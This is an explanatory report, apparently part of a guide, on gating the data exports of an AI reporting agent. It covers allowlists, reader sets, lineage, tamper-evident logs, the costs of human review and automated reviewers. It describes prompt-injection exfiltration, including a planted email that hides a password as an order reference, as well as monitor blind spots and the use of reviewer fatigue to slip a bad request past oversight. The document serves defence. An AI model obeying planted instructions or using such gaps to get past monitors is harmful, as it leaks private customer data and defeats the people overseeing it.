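The checkers take a course and have to pass an assessment in which they review sample requests. The course covers the statistics of disclosure and how to respond when someone is unhappy about a rejection, which an ordinary manager has to work out alone. Checkers can also approve a request subject to a change, which makes it easier to object because the researcher can still get the result after fixing it.

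The checkers have far more time than most people who supervise agents. Most checks take less than 30 minutes, and most requests get an answer within seven days, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). Volunteers at the ledger screen typically took 33 seconds. The checkers' workload is also light. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) counts 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. With two checkers per request and a core team of about a dozen, each person does roughly five checks a month. Anthropic, by contrast, describes developers who face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day.

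These checkers do refuse exports. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* attributes about 30% of rejections to unrounded counts, which could help someone identify a patient, and about 25% to insufficient context, which means the checkers couldn't tell what the files showed. A manager who couldn't tell what an agent's file showed might assume that the agent knows what it is doing.

This is good evidence that trained people will refuse exports, but it doesn't show how many risky files they miss. Software can also do part of the checking. SACRO, a British research project, developed principles for tools that review each output first and give the checker a recommendation. A program can find an unrounded count more reliably than a person, which leaves the checker more time for questions such as whether two tables together would identify someone.

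A company can copy the rule about missing context even for exports that don't justify a half-hour review. If the gateway can't establish which sources a file came from, the reviewer should refuse it until someone can explain what it contains.

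## Combining the controls in one export path

To protect the weekly report, the gateway has to apply these controls together, and it can't rely on the agent's description of a message. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a trading system in which orders above a set dollar value need a person's approval. Infrastructure downstream of the agent applies the threshold, so the agent can't avoid approval by misreporting an order's value. The gateway should likewise count the customers in a report itself, and identify the job from the agent's login rather than from a field the agent fills in.

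### The order of the checks

The gateway makes a read-only copy of each message, m, and applies the policy below. The job's allowlist contains the six readers' exact addresses and any websites the report may link to.

```
decide(m):
    if someone has pressed stop, or a record needed below is missing: HOLD

    # 1. Recipient
    for each address and link in m:
        if the job's allowlist does not contain it: REFUSE

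    # 2. Reader set
    ask = empty list
    for each source s in the lineage of m:
        if any recipient is outside readers(s):
            if the owner of s has ruled out exceptions: REFUSE
            add the owner of s to ask

    # 3. Volume
    if m would take this week's count of customers over the cap:
        add the owner of the customer data to ask

    # 4. Approval
    if anyone in ask has not approved this exact m: HOLD, and ask them
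    otherwise: SEND

send(m):
    in one step: run decide(m) again, stop unless the answer is SEND,
        count the customers, use up the approvals, log "sending"
    connect, and check the server's certificate
    transmit m with its identifier, and log the result
```

The order of the first three checks affects how much work they take. It doesn't change which messages go out, because a message has to satisfy all of them or get an owner's approval. The recipient check is a quick lookup, and the reader-set check needs its result to know which people will receive the message. Both can refuse a message outright, so they come before the volume cap, which can only refer it to a person. The reviewer comes after all three checks to see their results and avoid spending time on messages the gateway would refuse. The connection comes last because data leaves through it, and it uses mutual TLS for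 the auditor's copy.

The policy treats a link as a destination because clicking it can send data to another site, as in the attack on Slack's assistant.

The gateway repeats the checks before sending a message because approval may take hours, and a reader may leave the company in the meantime. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, warns that attackers can exploit an old "allow" decision if a system checks permissions only when it starts.

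The gateway has to check a message against the cap and add its customers to the count in one step. Otherwise, two messages that each name 15 different customers could both pass a cap of 22 before the gateway had counted either, and the agent would export data on 30 customers.

### What the gateway stores

To run this policy, the gateway needs the allowlist, the reader sets and their owners, the lineage of each session and file, the customers it has already counted, and any frozen drafts and approvals. If the agent reports averages, the gateway also needs a record of past averages.

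Microsoft's open format for such rules, the Agent Control Specification, requires the program that runs the agent to keep this memory. That program passes each check a snapshot of the session so far, including earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of what the agent has read. In Microsoft's example, a Slack token is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. If the snapshot omits that document, the check will wrongly allow the post.

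A simpler design stores only two flags per session, one for having read untrusted content and one for having read sensitive data. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) describes a customer-support agent whose policy check works this way, with the first flag on from the start of every session. This is easy to build, but a flag for sensitive data can't distinguish Tom, who may read the sales inbox, from Ruth, who may not.

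The log needs protection too, because an attacker who can edit it can hide a leak. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) links the entries with hashes:

Hₜ = SHA-256(Hₜ₋₁ ‖ eventₜ ‖ snapshot hash)

Each hash covers the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to another system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also advise giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete log entries.

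OWASP's *2. Input threats* suggests logging each tool call with the tool, its arguments or a hash of them, the identity that made the call, the target, whether a person approved the call, and identifiers that link the steps of a longer task. Hashes are safer than full arguments here because a log of complete reports would hold a second copy of the customer data.

### Four exports

On a normal Monday, the agent submits the managers' version, which names 12 customers with cancelled orders or disputed bills. All five addresses are on the list, all five managers may see data from every source, and 12 is below the cap of 22, so the gateway sends the report without asking anyone for approval. Ruth's version also passes because it contains only regional totals from the finance director's fixed query.

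If the agent misspells Ruth's address, the gateway refuses to send the message because the misspelled address isn't on the allowlist. If this check failed, the reader-set check should still stop the message, because the address belongs to nobody in the set. But if a staff member made the typo when entering Ruth's address in the gateway's records, both checks would accept it every week. Sending a harmless test message and then phoning Ruth to ask whether it arrived would catch the mistake.

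**Raw rows sent to the auditor.** The agent attaches report.csv, which contains the week's order rows. Ruth is an approved recipient, but the file's lineage shows that it came from rows she isn't allowed to read. The finance director has ruled out exceptions for those rows, so the gateway refuses to send the file. If someone had labelled the rows wrongly, the volume cap would hold a file covering 300 customers for a reviewer, but not one covering 15.

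Months ago, a colleague emailed a database password to the sales inbox. A planted email now gets the agent to include that password in the managers' summary, disguised as an order reference. The gateway sends the summary because the managers are allowed to read the inbox, and the report is its usual length and names the usual 12 customers. An attacker who can read one manager's mail then has the password.

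The table adds four further cases.

| Case | What stops it | Backup if that check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped address | Recipient check | Reader set, unless the error is in the gateway's own records |
| Raw rows to the auditor | Reader set | Volume cap, then a reviewer, if the file covers enough customers |
| Password disguised as an order reference, sent to managers | Nothing | None |
| Password in a link to an outside website | Recipient check, which covers links | None |
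| Impostor posing as the accounting firm's server | Certificate check | None |
| False figures from a planted email | Nothing | A manager may notice |
| Two averages that reveal a salary | Nothing in this policy | A comparison with past averages, if the company adds one |

*Environment Steering* (2026) calls a destination allowlist a sufficient defence against data theft when the user's task names the destination, whatever the message contains. That claim is too strong if the allowlist checks only the recipient field and ignores links. The claim also leaves out leaks that involve no attacker, such as the raw rows. Nylas claims less for its own email checks, acknowledging that policy code can't interpret meaning and so won't detect a hostile message to a valid recipient.

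### When a check fails or is unavailable

The gateway can refuse a message for good, or hold it and try again later. It holds a message when the staff directory is down or the lineage record is incomplete, because it can't check whether the message is safe. Nylas, Microsoft and the national agencies all recommend this kind of default, which engineers call failing closed. The gateway should also hold messages when it can't write to the log, because otherwise an attacker could disable the log and then send data unrecorded.

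Failing closed doesn't have to stop every export. The agencies also recommend that systems keep working in part when a component fails. If the lineage service is down, the gateway can still send Ruth her regional totals, because it runs that query itself and so has a record of where the figures came from.

If the server's certificate is wrong, the gateway closes the connection before sending any data, then restores the customer count and the approvals. If the connection drops partway through the transfer, the gateway does not restore them, because the report may have arrived.

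### Granting an urgent exception

Suppose Ruth falls ill on the day her firm has to finish the audit, and her colleague asks for the report at a different address. The gateway would refuse, because the address isn't on the list. The request may be genuine, but an attacker could send exactly the same email. An exception could work like this:

1. A member of staff, not the agent, opens a request on the gateway's page and gives the reason.
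2. Someone phones the accounting firm, on a number the company already had, to confirm the colleague's name and address.
3. The finance director and a second person review the frozen message and approve it. Each signs in again first, as Stevens requires for some approvals, so that nobody can approve it from a computer left unlocked.
4. The gateway allows that message to go to that address within the next two hours. It does not change the allowlist or any reader set.
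5. The log records who asked and why, who approved, which check they overrode and when the exception expired. Someone who was not involved reviews the entry the next working day.

When one agent delegates its powers to another, the agencies recommend expiry timers and a record of every grant. Both also make sense for exceptions granted by people. No exception should turn off the log or the certificate check. If the gateway is down, a member of staff can email the totals, and the agent still cannot send anything.

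### Whether the layers multiply

The usual argument for using several controls is that their failure rates multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if control i misses a share mᵢ of attacks and the controls fail independently, the share that gets past all n of them is m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

Suppose an allowlist stops 90% of bad exports and a volume cap stops half of the rest. Both rates are assumptions. Suppose a person then reviews the remaining bad exports and approves 32.5% of them, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did when they saw a log of the agent's actions.

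| Bad exports | Pass the allowlist | Pass the cap | Reviewer approves | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, at the assumed rates | 10% | 50% | 32.5% | 1.6% |
| All small and sent to an approved recipient | 100% | 100% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

If bad exports of the second kind make up a fifth of all bad exports and the assumed rates hold for the rest, the share that gets through rises from 1.6% to about 7.8% (0.2 × 32.5% + 0.8 × 1.6%). An attacker who knows about the allowlist and the cap will make every attempt small and send it to an approved recipient.

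The calculation also assumes that a person reviews every export that passes the automatic checks. Under the policy above, nobody reviews those exports, so the hidden password goes out every time. Asking the head of sales to approve each managers' summary would reduce this risk, but she would have to recognise a password among the order references.

Yang (2026) tested the independence assumption in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 1,119 agent actions, including 560 that a gate should block. The gates were a set of 174 text-matching rules and several language models acting as judges.

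| Pair of gates | Each alone misses | Predicted to miss together | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge mostly missed different actions, while the two judges often missed the same ones. Using judges from different companies didn't clearly help. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Knight and Leveson found a similar pattern long before language models, in programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

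Yang also found that improving one gate doesn't necessarily improve the whole system. Extra rules reduced the rule set's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. This suggests that a company with one AI scanner on its outgoing mail would gain more from adding a reader-set check than from adding a second AI scanner. It also suggests that the company should test the whole gateway with known bad exports, rather than each check separately.

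These results don't show that rules and judges will always fail independently. The rules missed 52.9% of the cloud and network actions they weren't written for. Yang's study also included no attacker who adapted to the gates. It had no human reviewers either, so whether "refer to a person" counted as a catch depended on the definition used, and changing that definition reversed five of the study's conclusions.

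### Designs that need no gate

A company can avoid depending on an approval gate if the agent that writes the report has no way to send it. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an assistant that summarises a user's email through a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the assistant into forwarding sensitive messages to an attacker. OWASP's remedies are a plugin that can only read mail, a login with read-only access, or a user who reviews every draft and presses send. It treats rate limits as a way to reduce the damage, not to prevent it.

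An assistant with a read-only plugin or login cannot send data out by email. But when a user has to press send on each draft, that click is also an approval gate, and it provides little protection if the user doesn't read the draft. Stevens still prefers drafts for the riskiest messages. After testing the support agent on sample tickets, he concludes that replies with no customer data can go out once an employee approves them, while replies with account data should stay drafts that an employee sends.

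For the weekly report, the agent could save its text to a folder, and an ordinary scheduled program could send it to the six fixed readers. The agent then can't choose the recipients, but it writes the text, so the password could still reach the managers. Ruth's totals avoid this because the program runs a fixed query and fills in a fixed layout. They hardly need an AI agent, and the national agencies advise companies to consider simpler solutions for repetitive tasks.

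### Splitting the agent

If the job needs both private data and contact with outsiders, the company can split these between two agents. One reads the database and the inbox and writes the report, but has no network access. The other answers emails from the accounting firm about deadlines and formats, but can't see customer data. A planted email can mislead either agent, but the first can't send anything and the second has no customer data to leak. How well this split limits leaks depends on what the first agent may pass to the second, so ideally it passes nothing. If Ruth asks why a figure changed, the second agent refers the question to an employee.

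Eisenach and colleagues apply the same idea to software. One agent builds a program but can't run the finished version, and another runs it but can't change it. The build and run stages have no network access. A separate download stage fetches the components and receives only public lists of what the program needs.

Where the company makes the split affects whether private data is protected. In the dual-LLM design, which CaMeL builds on, the planning model leaves untrusted text to a second model that has no tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which this doesn't protect private data. The plan is to read Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, ask the second model for a reply based on both, and send the reply to the attacker. The attacker can't trigger a new tool call, but can write "include the notes" in the email, and the planned reply will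 then include them.

Labels prevent this leak because the reply inherits the notes' private label, so a monitor blocks it. The monitor also blocks an honest reply that reveals nothing.

*Trident* (2026) also separates policy writing, using one model to plan, another to read untrusted data and a third to write the policy. The third model never receives tool results or the planner's requests, so text planted in an email can't cause it to relax a rule. Ordinary code checks every model's output. For a weekly report whose rules rarely change, a person can write the policy instead.

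Splitting the work between a reading agent and an acting agent leaves the acting agent with less information. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that the reading agent may process a lot of text when the acting agent needs only a little of it, and that something has to select that part without letting an attacker's instructions through.

### Delay, recall and revocation

Some mistakes become obvious only when a person reads the finished report. The gateway could send the managers a copy of Ruth's version at nine and deliver hers at noon. A manager who notices customer names where there should be regional totals can then cancel the delivery with a stop button. The delay helps only if someone reads the copy in time, and any approval has to remain valid until noon.

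Nylas warns that once the company has sent Ruth her copy, nobody can recall it. The company can ask her to delete it, but can't check that she has. If the company instead sends her a link that requires a login, it can withdraw access until she downloads a copy, which an auditor may well need to keep as evidence. The link should expire after a few weeks even if nothing goes wrong.

The company can make a leaked copy of the password from the sales inbox useless by replacing the password within minutes of discovering the leak. It can't do that for a salary or a customer's home address, so these deserve a longer delay or a person's approval before export.

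### What national cyber agencies and OWASP advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* supports most of this design. Besides logging and failing closed, it recommends mutual TLS for every call between agents and services, separate roles for agents that read and agents that act, and human approval where errors would have serious consequences. Network egress is one of its examples of where approval is needed. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Read strictly, the guidance would require a person to approve Ruth's copy every week. The finance director's approval of a fixed template might be enough, but the guidance doesn't discuss standing approvals.

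The agencies also suggest having several agents agree before an action with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Yang's results are a reason for caution, because agents that run on similar models may agree on the same mistake.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the co-authors, published further advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre recommends blocking connections by default, using short-lived credentials and being able to halt an agent immediately. It also warns against relying only on safeguards built into a model. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

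OWASP has also raised excessive agency from sixth in its 2025 list of risks for language model applications to third in the 2026 edition, which draws on thousands of real incidents. OWASP (2026) has taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce rules while agents run.

The six agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data. In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice. A reporting agent that can read the whole customer database and the sales inbox is hard to reconcile with the agencies' advice. An agent that sees only regional totals comes much closer to following it, but the managers would then have to look up the cancelled orders themselves.

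## What the controls cost in useful work

Every check in the gateway also stops or slows some legitimate work. A company that counts only the leaks it prevents cannot tell when another check does more harm than good. The checks hinder work in five ways.

| Cost | Example for the weekly report | Where the company can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that become impossible | Without the inbox, the agent can't list cancelled orders | Requests that staff stop making |
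| False refusals | A wrong label blocks the auditor's totals | The gateway's log |
| Delay | The report waits a day for a manager who is travelling | Time from request to delivery |
| Reviewers' time | The head of sales reads a held message | Minutes per decision |
| Upkeep | Someone updates the allowlist and renews certificates | IT staff's hours |

Tasks that the controls make impossible are easy to overlook, because nobody logs a refusal when a feature is missing, such as the agent mode that Lockdown Mode turns off. Upkeep is also easy to underestimate. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

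### Office tasks with the checks on

Kravchenko and colleagues measured lost work by running agents with and without APPA, their label-checking system. They used three models and two prompts, one ordinary and one that encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in documents.

The paper's own test suite, Bench-Corp, has 20 office scenarios, 16 of which require the agent to send email. In one, the agent sends each member of a team their own performance review and nobody else's. In another, it passes on a whistleblower's allegations without revealing who made them, then confirms receipt to the whistleblower. In a third, it sends a merger brief to two executives, one of whom is not allowed to read all of it. The second suite, AgentThreatBench, has 24 tasks built around known attacks on agents.

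| Suite | Version | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench-Corp, 600 runs each | Unguarded | 91.0% | 32.8% |
| | APPA | 89.2% | 0% |
| AgentThreatBench, 720 runs each | Unguarded | 90.0% | 32.6% |
| | APPA | 70.8% | 0% |

The table pools the models and prompts. When these are separated, APPA's completion rates ranged from 64.2% to 91%, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. The protection lowered completion by about 2 percentage points on one suite and 19 on the other. The larger figure is probably the better guide, because Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's features. The unguarded rates include runs in which the agent both finished the task and carried out the attack.

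Part of the 19-point loss comes from the scoring. Of APPA's 210 failures on AgentThreatBench, 154 were in tasks where an attacker had tampered with the agent's stored notes. More than half of those 154 came from three tasks in which the agent answered correctly in APPA's fixed format, but the scoring program checked for an exact phrase. A fixed format still restricts reports that have to explain something in prose.

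A separate test shows how much false refusals depend on the level of detail in the rules. It included 30 deliveries to the right person and 30 to the wrong one. APPA withheld all 30 wrong deliveries and completed 24 of the right ones. In the other six, the agent used the wrong tool to reply or reworded a required acknowledgement. Two versions of FIDES, which Kravchenko and colleagues configured themselves, also withheld the wrong deliveries but blocked all 30 right ones, because their rules didn't give each record its own list of readers.

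How many tasks an agent completes also depends on what it can do after a refusal. With one of the models, APPA completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks. This fell to 35% when refusals no longer came with a usable way to fix the problem, and to 56.5% when the agent couldn't open restricted data in a separate branch of its work. A gateway that refuses raw order rows should therefore point the agent to the approved totals query, which it can do without revealing a volume cap.

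Automatic checks add almost no delay. Hossain and colleagues' lineage monitor took a median of 24 milliseconds per check. It flagged or failed to assess 7 of 120 legitimate requests, so a strict gateway would have held about 6% of them.

### Coding without a shell

Eisenach and colleagues tested the agent L3M on 37 coding tasks, with and without a shell, a tool that runs almost any command. L3M had three attempts at each task. With the shell, it solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once. Without it, that figure fell to 27.0%, and the number of successful attempts fell from 34 to 18. Claude Code with its permission checks off solved 59.5%, but L3M is an early, untuned version, so the gap between the two can't be attributed to the controls alone.

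They then restored the shell and had a second model review every command. The agent solved 40.5% of tasks when the system automatically approved commands with unresolved disagreements, and 43.2% when it refused them. Each task counts for 2.7 percentage points, so neither figure differs clearly from 41.7%, and a test this small could miss a loss of several points. Review added about 85% more model calls, 50% more tokens (the units of text that models process) and a median of 8.6 seconds per reviewed command. Only 2.4% of the reviewed commands ended in a disagreement that would normally go to a person.

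Removing the shell would probably do less harm to a fixed report than it did to the coding tasks. Coding often needs commands that nobody could list in advance, whereas the weekly report needs one query, one inbox search and one way to send. The coding test is a closer match for an agent that writes its own analysis code to answer managers' unplanned questions. Nobody will notice the 8.6 seconds that review adds to a weekly email. But the coding tasks were ordinary, so the test doesn't show how many bad exports the second model would catch.

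### When to ask a person

Suppose an export has a probability p of being bad, and sending a bad one costs the company L. Asking a person costs c in review time. The reviewer refuses a share r of bad exports, which saves p·r·L on average, and a share q of good ones, each of which costs d. Since nearly all exports are good, asking is better than sending without review if

p·r·L > c + q·d

For volunteers who used the ledger screen, r was 0.758, q was 0.142 and a typical review took 33 seconds, so c is $0.55 at $60 an hour. Suppose a wrongly refused export costs $5 and a leak costs $50,000. Asking for approval then costs 0.55 + 0.142 × 5 = $1.26 per export and prevents an expected loss of 0.758 × 50,000 × p = $37,900 × p, where p is the probability that the export is a leak. Asking therefore saves money if p is above 1.26 ÷ 37,900, or about 1 in 30,000.

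The dollar amounts are assumptions. If a leak of regional totals would cost only $500, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a leak is above about 1 in 300. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a simpler rule for agents that can act or hand over to a person. It counts only the person's time as the cost of handing over, so in effect it assumes that the person is always right. Under that rule, with the same figures, the gateway would ask when the chance of a leak is above 1 in 91,000.

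The probability p that an export leaks data is the hardest number to estimate. Even after 5,000 exports without a leak, a company can conclude only that p is below about 1 in 1,700, at 95% confidence, and an agent that exports one report a week would take almost a century to reach 5,000. Companies therefore have to judge which exports are riskier, such as those to a new recipient or from a source the agent has not used before.

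The gateway can also refuse an export without asking anyone. With a $5 cost for a false refusal, this is cheaper than asking once p exceeds about 1 in 3,200, because the reviewer would still approve 24.2% of the bad exports. If a false refusal costs $500, perhaps because the auditor would miss a deadline, asking is the best option between about 1 in 530 and 1 in 29. Asking can be the best of the three options only if

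r > q + c/d

With the $5 cost, reviewers have to refuse more than about 25% of dangerous requests. The testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, which is too low unless they were also much quicker than the volunteers and refused fewer good requests.

### When frequent requests make reviewers careless

The table shows how the threshold changes with the refusal rates from the Anthropic study when the other numbers in the $50,000 example stay the same.

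| Reviewer | r | Asking beats sending if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with the ledger screen | 75.8% | 1 in 30,000 |
| Testers early in a session | About 17% | 1 in 6,700 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% | 1 in 2,000 |

This still doesn't account for how each request can make the reviewer less careful with the next one. Suppose a company has 100 exports a day. Ten each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of being bad, and the other 90 each have a 1 in 20,000 chance. All 100 are above the 1 in 30,000 threshold, so the rule requires asking about every one.

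If r stays at 75.8%, asking about all 100 saves $120 a day after costs, compared with $63 for asking about only the riskier ten. But if the extra requests push r below about 58%, asking about only the ten is better. At 13.6%, asking about all 100 loses $82 a day. Even if such careless reviews took no time and blocked no good exports, they would save only $44 a day. The rule therefore works only if the company first limits how many requests each reviewer gets.

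*Oversight Has a Capacity* reaches a similar result by simulation. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests. Its reliability then falls by 2 percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system referred every action to the reviewer, and 42% got through when it referred 64% of actions.

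An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one bad request among 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the system referred 88% of routine actions for review, and never when it referred 26%. These results follow from a fatigue curve that the paper assumed and did not measure on people. The paper's agreement score of 0.52 came from three language models playing cautious, pragmatic and strict reviewers.

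### Replacing the reviewer with a model

If people approve most of what they see, a company might do better with a model that reviews every action without tiring. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) connects this argument to the thousands of agents that companies may soon run.

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. A quick filter gives each action a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the same model reasons about the case at more length and can overrule the block. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic published these error rates:

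| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Real actions beyond the user's wishes missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false refusals but lets through three times as many attempts to send data out. That trade-off makes sense for coding, where a false refusal usually means one retry. A company might choose differently for exports. If a false refusal costs $5 and a leak costs $50,000, the quick filter alone is cheaper when more than about 1 in 4,800 exports is bad.

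In the Anthropic test with paid testers, a later version of auto mode kept its 89% block rate even in long sessions. Adding the human reviewers would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943 of 1,053, because they refused just 6 commands that auto mode allowed.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because a model graded the sessions and because users who chose auto mode may have used it for different work.

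OpenAI offers a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for Codex. OpenAI says that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review, which approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. OpenAI also says that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), an article on configuring Codex, gives detection rates of 90.3% for actions beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% for prompt injections.

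Results vary widely between tests. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 5.83% of prompt injections succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review, and none of 720 succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

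BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much less favourable result. It summarises a stress test of 128 scenarios, with requests that varied in risk and in how much they could affect. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones (19.8%). It missed so many partly because it doesn't review every action, such as edits to files inside the project. Among actions that did qualify for review, it still missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model.

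Vague consent is probably part of the problem, as in Anthropic's own tests. A gateway can reduce how much the model has to guess by giving it the approved recipients, the reader sets and the user's original restriction.

### Exports that nobody can recall

Even an accurate automatic reviewer can't decide everything. If auto mode wrongly blocks a command, the agent tries another route, but the company can't get back an email that auto mode wrongly let through to the auditor. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Under its rules, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets externally, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

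*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends letting automatic policy handle low-risk, reversible actions while keeping human review for those that are irreversible, external, new or uncertain. It also recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

L3M also sorts actions by whether it can undo them, but it skips review for an irreversible action if a person has limited its reach in advance, for example to one named server. This is too lenient for exports, because an agent could still send raw customer rows to an approved auditor. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that a limited destination doesn't make every disclosure acceptable.

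Releasing data to someone new remains the data owner's decision, even if a model would make fewer mistakes. That justifies asking the owner to make a few well-informed decisions, but not to approve every email. The gateway could let an automatic reviewer hold a suspicious export, but never let it add a recipient or expand the set of permitted readers.

### Sampling, batches and templates

A company can also save reviewers' time by having them check some exports, many at once, or a pattern in advance.

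| Method | Can it stop a single bad export? | Main cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Only if the export is in the sample and the reviewer refuses it | Time grows with the share sampled | Frequent exports that could leak a little each time |
| Batch review | Yes, if the reviewer or the software finds it | Early messages wait for the rest | Many similar letters |
| Approval by template | Only if it breaks the template | Setting up and renewing the template | Reports with a fixed layout |

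Sampling works poorly against a single theft. If a reviewer sees a random 10% of exports before they go out and refuses 75.8% of the bad ones, the company stops 7.6% of bad exports. Sampling works better against a leak that repeats every week. The chance of catching it within a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0758)⁵², or about 98%, but the first catch takes 13 weeks on average. If reviewers see the sample only after delivery, they can discover a leak but can't prevent the first bad export.

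Batch review saves more time. Reviewing 200 customer letters separately, at 33 seconds each, would take 110 minutes. A ten-minute check of the shared wording, the exceptions and the software's results would cost $10 instead of $110. The reviewer can also check part of the work before the batch is complete. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Checks partway through a task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, because people caught errors before the agent had built on them.

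A reviewer could check the query and the first letter before the agent prepares the other 199. The study measured time rather than leaks, so this early check should not replace approval of the finished batch.

Templates save less time than they seem to. In Yan's study of people supervising an assistant, standing rules reduced the number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but they did not reliably reduce total time when the time spent writing the rules was included. Rules can also become too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without review, and Anthropic found that many of these rules allowed practically any command.

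Reviewing one weekly report for 33 seconds takes about 29 minutes a year. Setting up a template and renewing it every few months could easily take longer. A template is still worthwhile for the auditor's totals because it avoids delay and lets the reviewer focus on other requests. A template can't cover the free text in the managers' summary, so the head of sales could review each summary, which would cost about $29 a year. That is affordable as long as she doesn't also have to approve dozens of routine exports every day.
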